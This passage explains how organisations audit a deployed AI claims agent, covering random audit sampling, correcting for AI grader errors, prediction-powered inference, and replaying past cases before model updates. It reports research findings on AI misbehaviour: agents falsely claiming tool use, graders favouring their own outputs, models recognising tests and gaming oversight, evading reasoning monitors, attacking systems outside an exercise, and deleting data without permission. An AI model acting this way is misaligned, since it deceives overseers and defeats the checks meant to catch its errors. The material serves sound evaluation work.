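Held-out and out-of-distribution sets both become outdated as the work changes. An audit sample is a set of live cases that an organisation picks after deployment and grades to estimate the current error rate. It is the only test set that changes with the work, because July's sample comes from July's claims. If the insurer starts to cover electric bicycles, bicycle claims turn up in the next sample without anyone having to foresee them. But live claims arrive without correct answers, so the insurer has to pay for grading and allow for the graders' mistakes.

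### Drawing and weighting the sample

An audit has five steps:

1. **Draw cases at random.** The insurer lists every claim the agent finished that month, including those it rejected, and a program picks from the list by chance. Handlers who chose for themselves would probably favour strange or easy files.
2. **Hide the agent's answer and confidence.** A grader who sees that the agent was 99% sure may simply go along with it. In *Governance by Evidence* (2025), an audit of 1,000 records out of 19,405, the human reviewer saw the source text but not the AI's labels or reasons.
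3. **Grade.** A handler settles the claim from the file, and a program compares the result with what the agent did, under the same rule as on the held-out set.
4. **Weight.** If the insurer checked some kinds of claim more heavily than others, it counts each kind in proportion to its share of the month's work.
5. **Report an interval.** The estimate needs a margin of error, just as the graduation score did.

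Weighting matters because insurers have good reason to check unequally. A random sample of 500 claims would include only about 25 large ones, too few to say much about the most expensive mistakes. Suppose the insurer therefore draws the two kinds separately:

| Claims | In the month | Checked | Wrong | Error rate in sample | Share of all claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 95,000 | 200 | 4 | 2% | 95% |
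| Large | 5,000 | 300 | 30 | 10% | 5% |

The weighted estimate multiplies each group's error rate by its share of all claims and adds the results. This gives 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 10% = 2.4%, or about 2,400 wrong settlements. Pooling the sample without weights gives 34 errors in 500, or 6.8%. This is nearly three times the weighted estimate because large claims make up 60% of the sample but only 5% of all claims. An insurer that compared 6.8% with the 3% error rate at graduation would wrongly conclude that the agent had got much worse.

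The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(Σ W²e(1 − e)/n), where W is a group's share of all claims, e is its error rate in the sample and n is the number of its claims checked. Here the margin is 1.9 points, which gives an interval of 0.5% to 4.3%. The formula is unreliable with only four errors in the larger group, and a method better suited to small counts gives roughly 1.2% to 5.3%. Both intervals include 3%, so the sample is no evidence that the agent has changed.

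Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the routine claims. *CleanScore* (2026) advises assigning more checks to groups that have a large weight and vary a lot, and using pilot data to fix the split before seeing the audit's results. Checking about 450 routine and 50 large claims would shrink the overall margin to 1.3 points, but widen the margin for large claims alone from 3.4 points to about 8. The insurer may not want that if large claims account for most of the money.

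*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) groups outputs by the system's own stated confidence instead of by type of claim. The estimate holds even if that confidence is meaningless, because it is used only to form the groups, and the cases within each group are still picked at random. The paper also separates what the grades establish by themselves from what random sampling adds. By themselves, 500 grades with 34 errors prove only that between 34 and 99,534 of the month's claims were wrong. Any narrower range depends on the 500 claims having been picked at random.

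### Outcomes that arrive late or never

A handler can judge many claims from the file, but some errors show up only when a customer appeals or a repair bill arrives. Suppose that by the end of June customers have reopened 2% of January's settlements and 0.5% of May's. These rates aren't directly comparable, because May's customers have had less time to complain. The insurer should compare months over the same length of time after settlement, for example by the share of claims reopened within 60 days. That figure is always two months behind, so it is more useful for checking the graders than for early warning.

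Other outcomes appear only after certain decisions. If the agent overpays, a later invoice may reveal it, but if it wrongly rejects a claim, the file may close with the error unnoticed. Suppose the agent rejects 10,000 claims, 1,000 of those customers appeal, and handlers overturn 300 of the rejections. The insurer can learn little from the 30% success rate about the other 9,000 customers, who may have had weaker cases or given up. Without further checks, the share of wrong rejections could be anywhere from 3% to 93%. A random check of 300 rejections, whether or not the customer appealed, would estimate that share to within about six points.

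Netflix samples rejected work in this way. It uses a language model to write short explanations of why a member might like a title, and an AI grader to choose which ones to show. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that people rate about 300 explanations a week, including some that the grader rejected.

Reviewers cannot learn every outcome from the file. When a lender's system refuses a loan, nobody learns whether the applicant would have repaid. The lender can, at some cost, approve a small random share of the applicants it would normally refuse and see whether they repay. The problem is harder in medicine, where a sepsis alert that prompts early treatment may prevent the illness it predicted and then look like a false alarm in the record.

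Missing grades can also make a small error rate very uncertain. If handlers skip 20 of the 200 routine files because a document is missing, and find 4 errors in the rest, the error rate for all 200 could be anywhere from 2% to 12%. It is usually worth finding the missing documents before sampling more files.

### Human, program and AI graders

Expert graders disagree more than many organisations assume. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google, reports that two physicians' ratings commonly diverge by 30–40% or more.

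High agreement can also hide missed errors. In *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026), two people independently looked for defects in 80 conversations with a food-ordering agent. They agreed on 90%, but would have agreed on 74% by chance because most conversations had no defect. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was (0.90 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.61. One person flagged 15 conversations and the other flagged 9, including 8 that both flagged. In seven of the eight disagreements, one person had missed a real defect. An insurer that uses one grader per claim will therefore tend to underestimate the error rate. It can have two handlers independently grade some of the claims and a third settle disagreements.

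Programs are more consistent when a rule is precise. A program can compare the agent's log with the payment ledger and confirm that one payment went to the right account. In *Human-on-the-Bridge*, Bousetouane (2026) found agents that claimed to have updated a record without calling the tool that does so. Their final messages looked helpful, but a check of the log exposed the false claims without judgement by a person or a model. Such checks cover only written rules and cannot decide whether a damage estimate was fair.

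AI graders can read every claim and apply rules that are too loose for a program to check. How well they agree with people depends heavily on the task. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a 2023 study that found over 80% agreement with human preferences on general chat tasks. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 matched people's choices between chatbot answers 68% of the time. Consistent grades don't guarantee agreement with people, as *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* also describes two small graders whose highly consistent scores correlated only weakly with those of human raters.

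AI graders also favour their own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from US physicians and then rank all eight unlabelled answers to each question. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other models did, by an average of 1.22 positions. Better writing cannot explain the gap, because the rankings being compared are of the same answers. Telling the models which model had written each answer reduced the gap only slightly.

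An insurer whose agent and grader run on the same model can therefore expect lenient grades. Using a grader from another company helps, but perhaps less than hoped. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a study of more than 350 models in which the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even across providers. Another shared weakness is that length influences their ratings too much. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), AI ratings of a text's wordiness had a correlation of 0.87 with its length, compared with 0.44 for human ratings.

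Sometimes the grader detects an error but the software around it loses the information. Zhang and colleagues studied an ordering agent whose automatic gate flagged none of 100 test conversations, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in them. In a set of 220 conversations, the AI grader wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125. Of those notes, 114 concerned the shopping cart or order confirmation, but the scoring form had no heading for either, and the grader put 113 of them under "brand voice". The gate did not use the scores and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, stopped responding or broke a fixed rule. A test program had generated these conversations with many difficult situations, so the gate might miss fewer defects in conversations with ordinary customers.

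### Correcting for the grader's errors

If the insurer knows how often its grader is wrong, it can correct the error rate. It needs two figures. **Sensitivity** is the share of wrong settlements that the grader flags, and **specificity** is the share of right settlements that it passes. The grader's flags include the errors it catches and the right settlements it flags by mistake:

flagged = sensitivity × true error + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true error)

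Solving for the true error gives

true error = (flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to AI graders.

Suppose an AI grader with 80% sensitivity and 97% specificity flags 6% of the month's 100,000 claims. The true error rate is then (0.06 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.77, or about 3.9%. The agent therefore settled about 3,900 claims wrongly, and the grader flagged about 3,100 of them. It also flagged about 2,900 of the 96,100 claims settled correctly. Although the grader passes about 97% of correct settlements, nearly half of its flags are mistakes because correct settlements are so much more common than wrong ones.

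For the same reason, a small error in the measured specificity can greatly distort the estimated error rate. If the insurer measured the 97% on 200 correct settlements, the margin of error is about 2.4 percentage points, which alone means the true error rate could be anywhere from about 0.9% to 6.8%. The insurer would need to measure specificity on several thousand correct settlements to tell an error rate of 3% from one of 4%.

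The correction also fails when the grader is close to useless. If sensitivity and specificity add up to about 1, the grader flags right and wrong settlements about equally often, and the formula divides by almost zero. If the grader flags nothing, as in the ordering agent's case, the formula gives zero or a negative number whatever the true rate is. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the rate can't be estimated from a gate that flags nothing without independent human grades.

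Sensitivity and specificity may also change with the work, which is a less visible problem. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) tested how well GPT-5.4 could judge whether two items from reviews of scientific papers were similar. On 164 pairs, its sensitivity was 87% and its specificity 97%. The paper used these figures to correct results for 65,704 pairs, and acknowledges that the correction assumes both rates stay constant.

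That assumption can fail badly. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared two models on biology questions with known answers, and Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. Raw grades from a third model, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind, because Mistral was much worse at judging Gemma's answers. Applying the same correction to both models' scores put Gemma 33 points behind. An insurer that updates its agent should therefore measure the grader's accuracy again on the new agent's work, even if the grader has not changed.

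### Combining AI grades with human ones

**Prediction-powered inference** avoids relying on old figures for the grader's accuracy. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method, which combines many machine predictions with a few real measurements. The AI grades every claim, people grade a random sample of the same claims, and the difference between the AI's grades and theirs on that sample is used to correct the overall figure.

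Suppose the AI grader flags 6% of the month's claims as wrong. Handlers grade a random 500 and find 20 wrong (4%). The AI grader flags 32 of the same 500 (6.4%), including 16 of the 20 real errors. Its flag rate on the sample is 2.4 points too high, so the estimate for the whole month is 6% − 2.4% = 3.6%.

In this example, all that AI grading gains nothing. The margin of error is about 1.7 points, the same as for the 500 human grades alone, because the AI grader made as many mistakes on the sample (4 missed errors and 16 false flags) as there were errors to find. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by adjusting how much weight the AI grades get:

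estimate = human error rate on the sample + λ × (AI flag rate on all claims − AI flag rate on the sample)

The insurer ignores the AI grades when λ = 0 and uses the original method when λ = 1. The best weight here is about 0.49, which gives an estimate of 3.8%, plus or minus 1.4 points. To get the same precision without the AI grades, the insurer would have had to grade about 800 claims by hand, roughly 300 more than it did.

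*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that bad predictions make the method less efficient but do not bias it, as long as they are independent of the human-graded data. The insurer must therefore not tune the grader's prompt on the 500 human-graded claims, and it must draw those claims at random from the month it wants to measure.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives a rule of thumb that AI grades are worth using only if their squared correlation with human grades is at least 0.4, and that the grader is too poor if it is below 0.2. In the insurer's example the squared correlation is 0.38, just below the 0.4 threshold.

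Arawjo also warns against the common practice of treating an AI grader's grades as facts once it has been shown to agree well with people. In simulations with numeric scores, the risk of a false finding was often highest when agreement was "almost perfect". Using many AI grades narrows the interval, but a small consistent bias can still make it miss the true value. With 100,000 AI grades, the insurer's raw figure would be 6% with a margin of 0.15 percentage points, far from the true 3.9%.

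### Re-testing the grader

A grader needs its own held-out set of outputs that people have already graded, and it needs to be re-tested whenever its model, prompt or scoring form changes. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) compared three AI graders with their successors by having the old and new versions score the same research proposals. One new version, Qwen 3.6, was more lenient than its predecessor. Another, Mistral-Small 3.2, gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and when the researchers picked the top 30%, 59% of the selection changed. It still wrote a specific rationale for each proposal, so someone who read a few of them might not have noticed the problem. The same version worked normally on code reviews, so testing a grader on one kind of work does not show that it will work on another.

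One proposal is to audit about 200 grading calls before a new version of the grader takes over. If the new grader gives nearly all cases the same score, the organisation should not use it. If the ranking of the cases has changed by more than the old grader's usual variation, the organisation should grade the old cases again. If only the average score has moved, it can adjust the scale.

Suppliers sometimes change a model without announcing it, so *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) retests the AI grader at regular intervals on a fixed set of human-graded cases, mixed in with live work. A decline in the agent cannot affect these old cases, so a shift in their scores must come from the grader. When Li replaced the grading model in the main experiment, the method attributed the change to the grader in all 60 runs. With a stricter grading prompt, which also lowered the live scores, it was right in 110 of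 120 runs.

Old cases cannot reveal every problem, however. *PromptOps* (2026) notes that an unchanged grader can lose agreement with people because the cases change. A claims grader developed without any electric bicycle claims might do well on the fixed set for years while misjudging every such claim. Detecting this requires new human grades, which Netflix collects every week. At least three people rate each explanation, the majority decides, and Kong and colleagues raise an alert if the AI grader scores more than two standard deviations below the average human rater. They run the same check separately on new titles.

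The Netflix grader passed every week of a five-week trial. The human limit adapts to difficult cases, but it also becomes easier to meet if raters grow careless and disagree more. Some of the most useful results came from reading the explanations, where reviewers found comparisons between stand-up comedy specials that shared tags but belonged to very different cultures. The agreement scores did not necessarily reflect this fault.

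### How far AI grading can replace people

*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) reviews the research and concludes that, in subjective areas, good AI graders agree with people at least as well as people agree with each other. This is the argument for replacing human graders with AI. If human graders differ by 30–40%, a cheaper grader that does no worse has some merit.

But a grader's agreement rate is a poor guide to whether it catches rare errors. If the agent were 97% accurate, a grader that passed every claim would agree with the handlers 97% of the time but catch no errors. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat AI grading as a minimum check for known problems and rely on people to read whole conversations. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues would let automatic checks clear low-risk outputs and send doubtful or high-risk ones to clinicians.

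Bousetouane proposes instead that experts write the scenarios, scoring guides and rules in advance and AI graders apply them in every run. This uses experts' time well, but rules written in advance, like any fixed test set, miss problems that their writers didn't anticipate. Bousetouane also works for ProofAgent.ai, which makes the software in the study.

On present evidence, the insurer can let AI graders do most of the reading, but it still needs some human grading. Both the Rogan–Gladen correction and prediction-powered inference need human grades to estimate the AI grader's error. A more accurate AI grader reduces the number of human grades needed, but the insurer can only confirm that accuracy by having people check the grader's work.

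### Privacy

Someone still has to read customers' files, and the law limits who can read them and why. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to process personal data for specified purposes and to use only the data necessary for them. US health privacy rules allow hospitals to use patient records for quality assessment, but generally only the minimum necessary. Privacy rules also slowed Anthropic's search for faults in 2025. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues write that separate organisations often hold the data, so the developer of a medical system may never see what happened to the patient.

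Each way of protecting customers' privacy during an audit has a drawback. Removing names and addresses protects customers, but a grader may need them to tell whether the agent paid the right person. A program can check this without showing anyone the name. With an AI grader, fewer employees read a file, but if an outside supplier runs the grader, the file goes to another company. If customers can refuse to take part, the sample represents only those who agreed. The insurer should at least compare them with those who refused, using what it already knows, such as the size and type of their claims.

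### Estimates without right answers

Some methods are meant to estimate accuracy without any grading. The simplest averages the system's stated confidence, so an agent that is 97% sure on average should be right 97% of the time. This works only if the agent's confidence matches its real success rate under present conditions. In OWE-Bench, agents overestimated their own scores by 21 points on average. Baek and colleagues found that using agreement between models can work better, but this method fails when the models make the same mistakes.

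No method of this kind can detect pure concept drift. When the insurer stops covering slow leaks, the claims, the agent's answers and its confidence all stay the same, so the estimate does too. The estimates can still help the insurer decide which claims to grade. If the agent's confidence drops on claims from one branch, the insurer can sample more of that branch's claims and weight the results to account for the oversampling.

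Public information about an agent is a weaker substitute for grading its live work. *AgentPulse* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) scores 50 AI agents from 18 public signals, such as benchmark results, downloads, social media posts and the time since the last update. Benchmarks make up 35% of the score, adoption 25%, and public sentiment and project health 20% each. For the 35 agents with public code, a score based only on benchmarks and sentiment correlated at 0.52 with the number of GitHub stars and 0.49 with the number of Stack Overflow questions.

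These are measures of popularity, and none of the paper's tests compares the score with an agent's error rate in use. Agents without public code or packages get zero for adoption, which dropped OpenAI Codex from second place on a coding benchmark to fourth overall among 11 agents. Gao and colleagues call this a limit of measurement and advise reading such rankings alongside benchmark results. The score also describes a product in general, while the insurer's agent has its own prompts, tools and claims. A high score therefore doesn't justify skipping a sample, though a sudden rise in complaints about the underlying product would be a good reason to grade an extra one.

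### Known-answer cases in live work

An organisation can also mix cases with known answers into the ordinary workload. At airports, software adds pictures of weapons or explosives to X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener notices them. Clinical laboratories run control samples with known concentrations alongside patients' samples, and hold back the patients' results if the controls come out wrong.

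The insurer could put 100 invented claims into the agent's queue each month and block the payments. These claims would run through the same servers, prompts and tools as real ones, unlike a test on a separate system, so they could expose a fault like the misrouted requests at Anthropic if enough of them took the faulty route. Staff would have to keep the invented claims out of the accounts and the audit sample. Because staff choose the mix of invented claims, the results would show whether the agent can handle those cases but would not estimate its error rate on real claims.

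Planted cases are especially useful for testing graders. To measure sensitivity, the insurer needs settlements known to be wrong. At a 3% error rate, it would have to grade about 3,300 random claims to find 100 of them. Instead, it can put 100 deliberately wrong settlements in the graders' queue. If the graders catch 80, their sensitivity is about 80%, with a margin of 8 points. The planted mistakes have to be as subtle as real ones. If they are so obvious that the graders catch 90, the insurer will use 90% in the correction and estimate a true error rate of 3.4% when it should be 3.9%.

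A language-model agent may also notice that a claim is invented, for instance because the customer has no history or the photo matches no real address, and may then handle it more carefully than it would a real one.

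## Tests a model can recognise, and replaying real cases

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It distorts a re-test only if it changes the model's behaviour. Suppose the claims agent wrongly settles 1% of the claims it identifies as tests and 4% of the rest. If it identifies 60% of the test claims, its measured error rate is 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 4% = 2.2%. The insurer then expects 2,200 wrong settlements a month but gets about 4,000. An update that only raised the share of test claims the agent identifies to 90% would lower the measured rate to 1.3% and look like an improvement.

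### What gives a test away

In October 2025, Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often understood when it was in a test. More detailed figures now exist for an OpenAI model, GPT-5.2. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared its real ChatGPT conversations with six groups of tests, using three measures:

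- **Detection.** A separate copy of GPT-5.2 reads a finished transcript and decides whether it came from real use or from a test.
- **Stated awareness.** A monitor reads the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, and looks for explicit statements that this is a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend).
- **Metagaming.** Another monitor looks for any reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee the work.

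| Source of the transcripts | Detected as a test | Stated awareness | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming (secretly working against instructions) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task) | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, public programming tasks | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| MonorepoBench, private programming tasks | 99.5% | 0% | 16.9% |
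| AIME, public mathematics problems | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA, private questions | 98.9% | 0% | 0.8% |

The detector seems to have relied mostly on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called `solution.py`. It recognised private tests almost as often as public ones, so familiarity with published questions cannot be the main explanation. Most of the real conversations it mistook for tests seem to have involved people informally trying out the model or wanting help with school assignments.

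A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works. The detector identified nearly all the AIME attempts as tests, but GPT-5.2 had reasoned about grading in only 1.5% of them. A model could also recognise a test without writing that down, and neither monitor would detect this.

The insurer could improve its tests by mixing real and invented claims, then asking a model to flag the invented ones and give its reasons. If the reasons include round sums or customers with no history, staff can correct those details and try again. The invented claims are realistic enough for this model when it flags them no more often than real ones.

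### Recognising a test and acting on it

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model in September, distinguishes metagaming from **oversight gaming**. A model is metagaming if it reasons about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. It is oversight gaming if the model also acts on this reasoning in a way that undermines what the test result would normally mean. A monitor judges whether this has happened by reading the chain of thought, which OpenAI acknowledges cannot prove what caused the behaviour. The insurer could get stronger evidence by running the same claims with and without a feature that reveals the test, and checking whether the agent's error rate changes.

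A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than usual because it thinks someone is watching, or worse because it thinks nothing real is at stake. The system card describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) that put GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity challenges where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra frequently considered in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated, so AISI could not tell whether it would also attack real systems. Astra's suspicion is not much reassurance, because in earlier security incidents other companies' models had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before going beyond their permitted limits.

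Stated awareness of being tested has risen in recent OpenAI models. Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, tested GPT-6 Astra in six environments designed to reveal deception and sabotage. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of the test in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At maximum effort, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Apollo saw low rates of misbehaviour but concluded that they were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment, partly because it had only three days for testing.

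The newest evidence comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists among the card's main findings that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz expects future Astra models to always be aware of tests unless OpenAI changes course. Two releases are too few to establish that, but anyone who re-tests an agent after each update should allow for the possibility that it has become more aware of tests.

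Stated awareness is also becoming a less reliable measure. In some tests reported in the November card, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning. GPT-6 Astra already wrote shorter reasoning than the model before it, and more often wrote almost none. If stated awareness falls after an update, the new model may just be writing less of its reasoning.

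### Replaying past work before an update

Real cases have none of the artificial features that give tests away. Replay means giving a model past real cases and scoring its new responses. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), published in June, presents a version called deployment simulation. OpenAI uses it to forecast how often a new model will misbehave, and an organisation could use it to check each update to a system that is already running. It has five steps:

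1. **Sample real openings.** A program picks user messages at random from recent conversations. It keeps each conversation up to that message and removes everything after it.
2. **Regenerate the next reply.** The new model answers in place of the old one, in a setting as close as possible to live use.
3. **Audit for new failures.** An automated search looks through the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed before.
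4. **Fix the graders and forecast.** The team adds any new kinds to its list, writes grading instructions for each kind and then leaves them unchanged. The share of replayed replies that a grader flags is the forecast for live use.
5. **Compare with live traffic.** After release, the same graders score real conversations with the new model. The team checks whether it missed any kind of failure, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction, and how close the forecasts were.

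The last step is unusual for a pre-release test. A forecast of 20 failures per 100,000 replies can be checked against live use, but a score on a fixed set can't, because it makes no prediction about live use. After checking its forecasts over several updates, an organisation would know how far to trust its own replays.

The insurer could use the first two steps to compare versions of its agent with less grading. Suppose it replays 5,000 of last month's claims through both the current version and a proposed update, with payments blocked, and the two disagree on 200. Handlers need to grade only those 200, because claims on which the versions agree cannot affect the difference in accuracy. If only the update is right on 60, only the current version is right on 110, and both are wrong on 30, the update makes 50 more errors. Its error rate is 1 percentage point higher, with a margin of error of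 about 0.5 points, which means roughly 1,000 extra wrong settlements a month. The comparison would not reveal mistakes where both versions give the same wrong answer.

### How good the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All the conversations came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and a program removed identifying information beforehand. The sample left out business accounts and conversations with attached files, so the results describe only part of ChatGPT's traffic.

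For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about tools. They registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release, but replaced them on 20 April after making the replay more realistic. They had not yet looked at the live results, so these could not have influenced the new forecasts. But the test does not quite reproduce a release-day decision. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were entirely retrospective.

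Replay was good at predicting the direction of large changes. Over the three updates from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, 13 rates of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the right direction for 12 of them. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of difficult prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave, predicted the right direction for 7. Three of the set's six misses concerned extremist content, where every version had a failure rate of 0.0% on these prompts, so the set could not predict a change. For another 14 rates that changed by less, replay got the direction right for 8 and Challenging Prompts for 9, so neither did much better than chance.

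The forecast rates were often close too. OpenAI reports that the median error across all the updates was a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically lead to a forecast of about 7 or 15. For GPT-5.4, replay gave better estimates than the difficult prompts for 6 of the 9 behaviours where the two could be compared. The average advantage just met the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, but the researchers do not treat this as confirmation because they had corrected an error in the estimates from the difficult prompts after seeing the outcomes.

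Overall, replay did no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as under the previous model. It was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average on the registered scoring rule was slightly worse. The March forecasts had not shown an overall gain either. Williams and colleagues explain that many rates barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and that the replay had a bias that mattered most for those rates. Replay had the smaller error for 8 of the 11 rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for 3 of the other 9.

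The result for large changes is encouraging, but a developer knows beforehand only which rates the replay predicts will change. Five of the GPT-5.4 forecasts were at least double or at most half the previous rate, and three of those five rates moved in the predicted direction. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
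|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting facts it doubts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools would have been a valuable warning, since the rate tripled almost exactly as predicted. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. Replay predicted that this would almost disappear, so a developer who relied on the forecast would have thought the problem solved. Instead, it became three times as common, and its rate was 21 times the forecast.

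Calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, was also the main test of whether the method could find new failures. The automated audit of replayed conversations was done afterwards, but it would have revealed the behaviour if it had been run before release. The researchers knew of no other significant new kind of misalignment in the ChatGPT traffic they studied. One success with a fairly common behaviour is weak evidence that the audit would find a rarer or subtler one.

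### Where the errors came from

A forecast can go wrong because the replay differs from live use or because people's messages change after the update. Williams and colleagues separated these by replaying GPT-5.4 on two sets of openings:

- **Replay environment.** They replayed GPT-5.4 on openings from its own live conversations and compared the result with its live rates. The model and the kind of messages were the same, so any difference beyond chance came from the replay.
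- **Change in messages.** They compared GPT-5.4's replies to openings from its own period with its replies to openings from GPT-5.2's period. The model and the replay were the same, so the difference came from the messages.

The replay environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the replay used different software to generate replies than the live service did, a fault they say they have since fixed. The effects of an environment error and a change in messages can partly cancel out, so one accurate forecast does not prove that a replay is realistic.

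The insurer can check its replay in the same way before it tests any update. It runs the current agent on last month's claims and compares the results with the agent's original decisions. If the agent rejects 8% of claims in the replay but rejected 5% in live use, the insurer should repair the replay before testing the update.

Changes in messages caused smaller errors, but rates did vary over time. For a typical behaviour, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. Changes to the system prompt during the deployment may explain some of this. The researchers had sampled from a long period to get a broad mix, but concluded that the most recent conversations might have been better.

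### Replaying an agent's actions

Replay is harder for an agent, because its next step depends on what its tools return. If the insurer replays a June claim in July and the agent looks it up in the live database, it will find that the claim has already been paid and may reject it as a duplicate. Restoring every database to its state in June may be impractical. Letting an untested version act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent.

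OpenAI's solution is to have another language model imitate the tools. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff had used Codex, the company's coding agent. They gave the simulator four aids:

- the original session, so that it could repeat a real result when the new model made the same request
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands
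- a database of past requests to tools and the responses
- read-only access to network services

To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge based on GPT-5.4 the real ending of a session and a replayed one, and asked which was real. The judge chose the replayed ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5% when it had all four, close to the 50% expected if it could not tell them apart. The researchers had tuned the simulator against this judge over eight rounds, so another model might still notice differences, although they had also strengthened the judge. Replaying GPT-5.4 on its own sessions gave more direct evidence, as the rates of misbehaviour were close to the live ones.

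OpenAI used the method again for GPT-6 Astra, replaying 54,218 internal Codex tasks with both Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without permission, in 34 of Astra's replays and 73 of Sol's. But it flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials. The company treats the result as evidence about use by its own staff, because outside users give the models different work.

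The replay was less convincing this time. The judge chose Astra's replayed endings as real in 42.6% of comparisons. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of replays and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% of the original sessions. The models may have recognised the test from the simulated tools. But the original sessions came from several models, and Astra may mention tests more often than they do even in real work. A comparison with Astra's own live sessions would help settle this. When OpenAI excluded every task on which either model's reasoning showed awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so stated awareness does not explain Astra's advantage.

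Replayed conversations were much harder to tell apart from real ones when the replay didn't involve simulated tools. In the ChatGPT study, the detector classified 5.1% of GPT-5.2's replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones. Stated awareness and metagaming were slightly rarer in replay than in live use.

### Replay with public conversations

Outside auditors rarely have access to a company's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators had offered people free access to ChatGPT if they agreed to have their anonymised conversations published. The researchers replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

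The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's recent data. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, only a little better than chance. Outside auditors usually can't read a model's reasoning either. When the graders couldn't see it, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, although that difference could be due to chance.

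An auditor could use such a replay to compare models roughly, but hardly to decide whether a rate is below a limit. WildChat consists of old ChatGPT conversations, so it may also predict the behaviour of OpenAI's models better than that of other companies' models. WildChat contains nothing like an insurer's claims files, and the study did not test public data for agents. An organisation with its own recent cases should use those instead.

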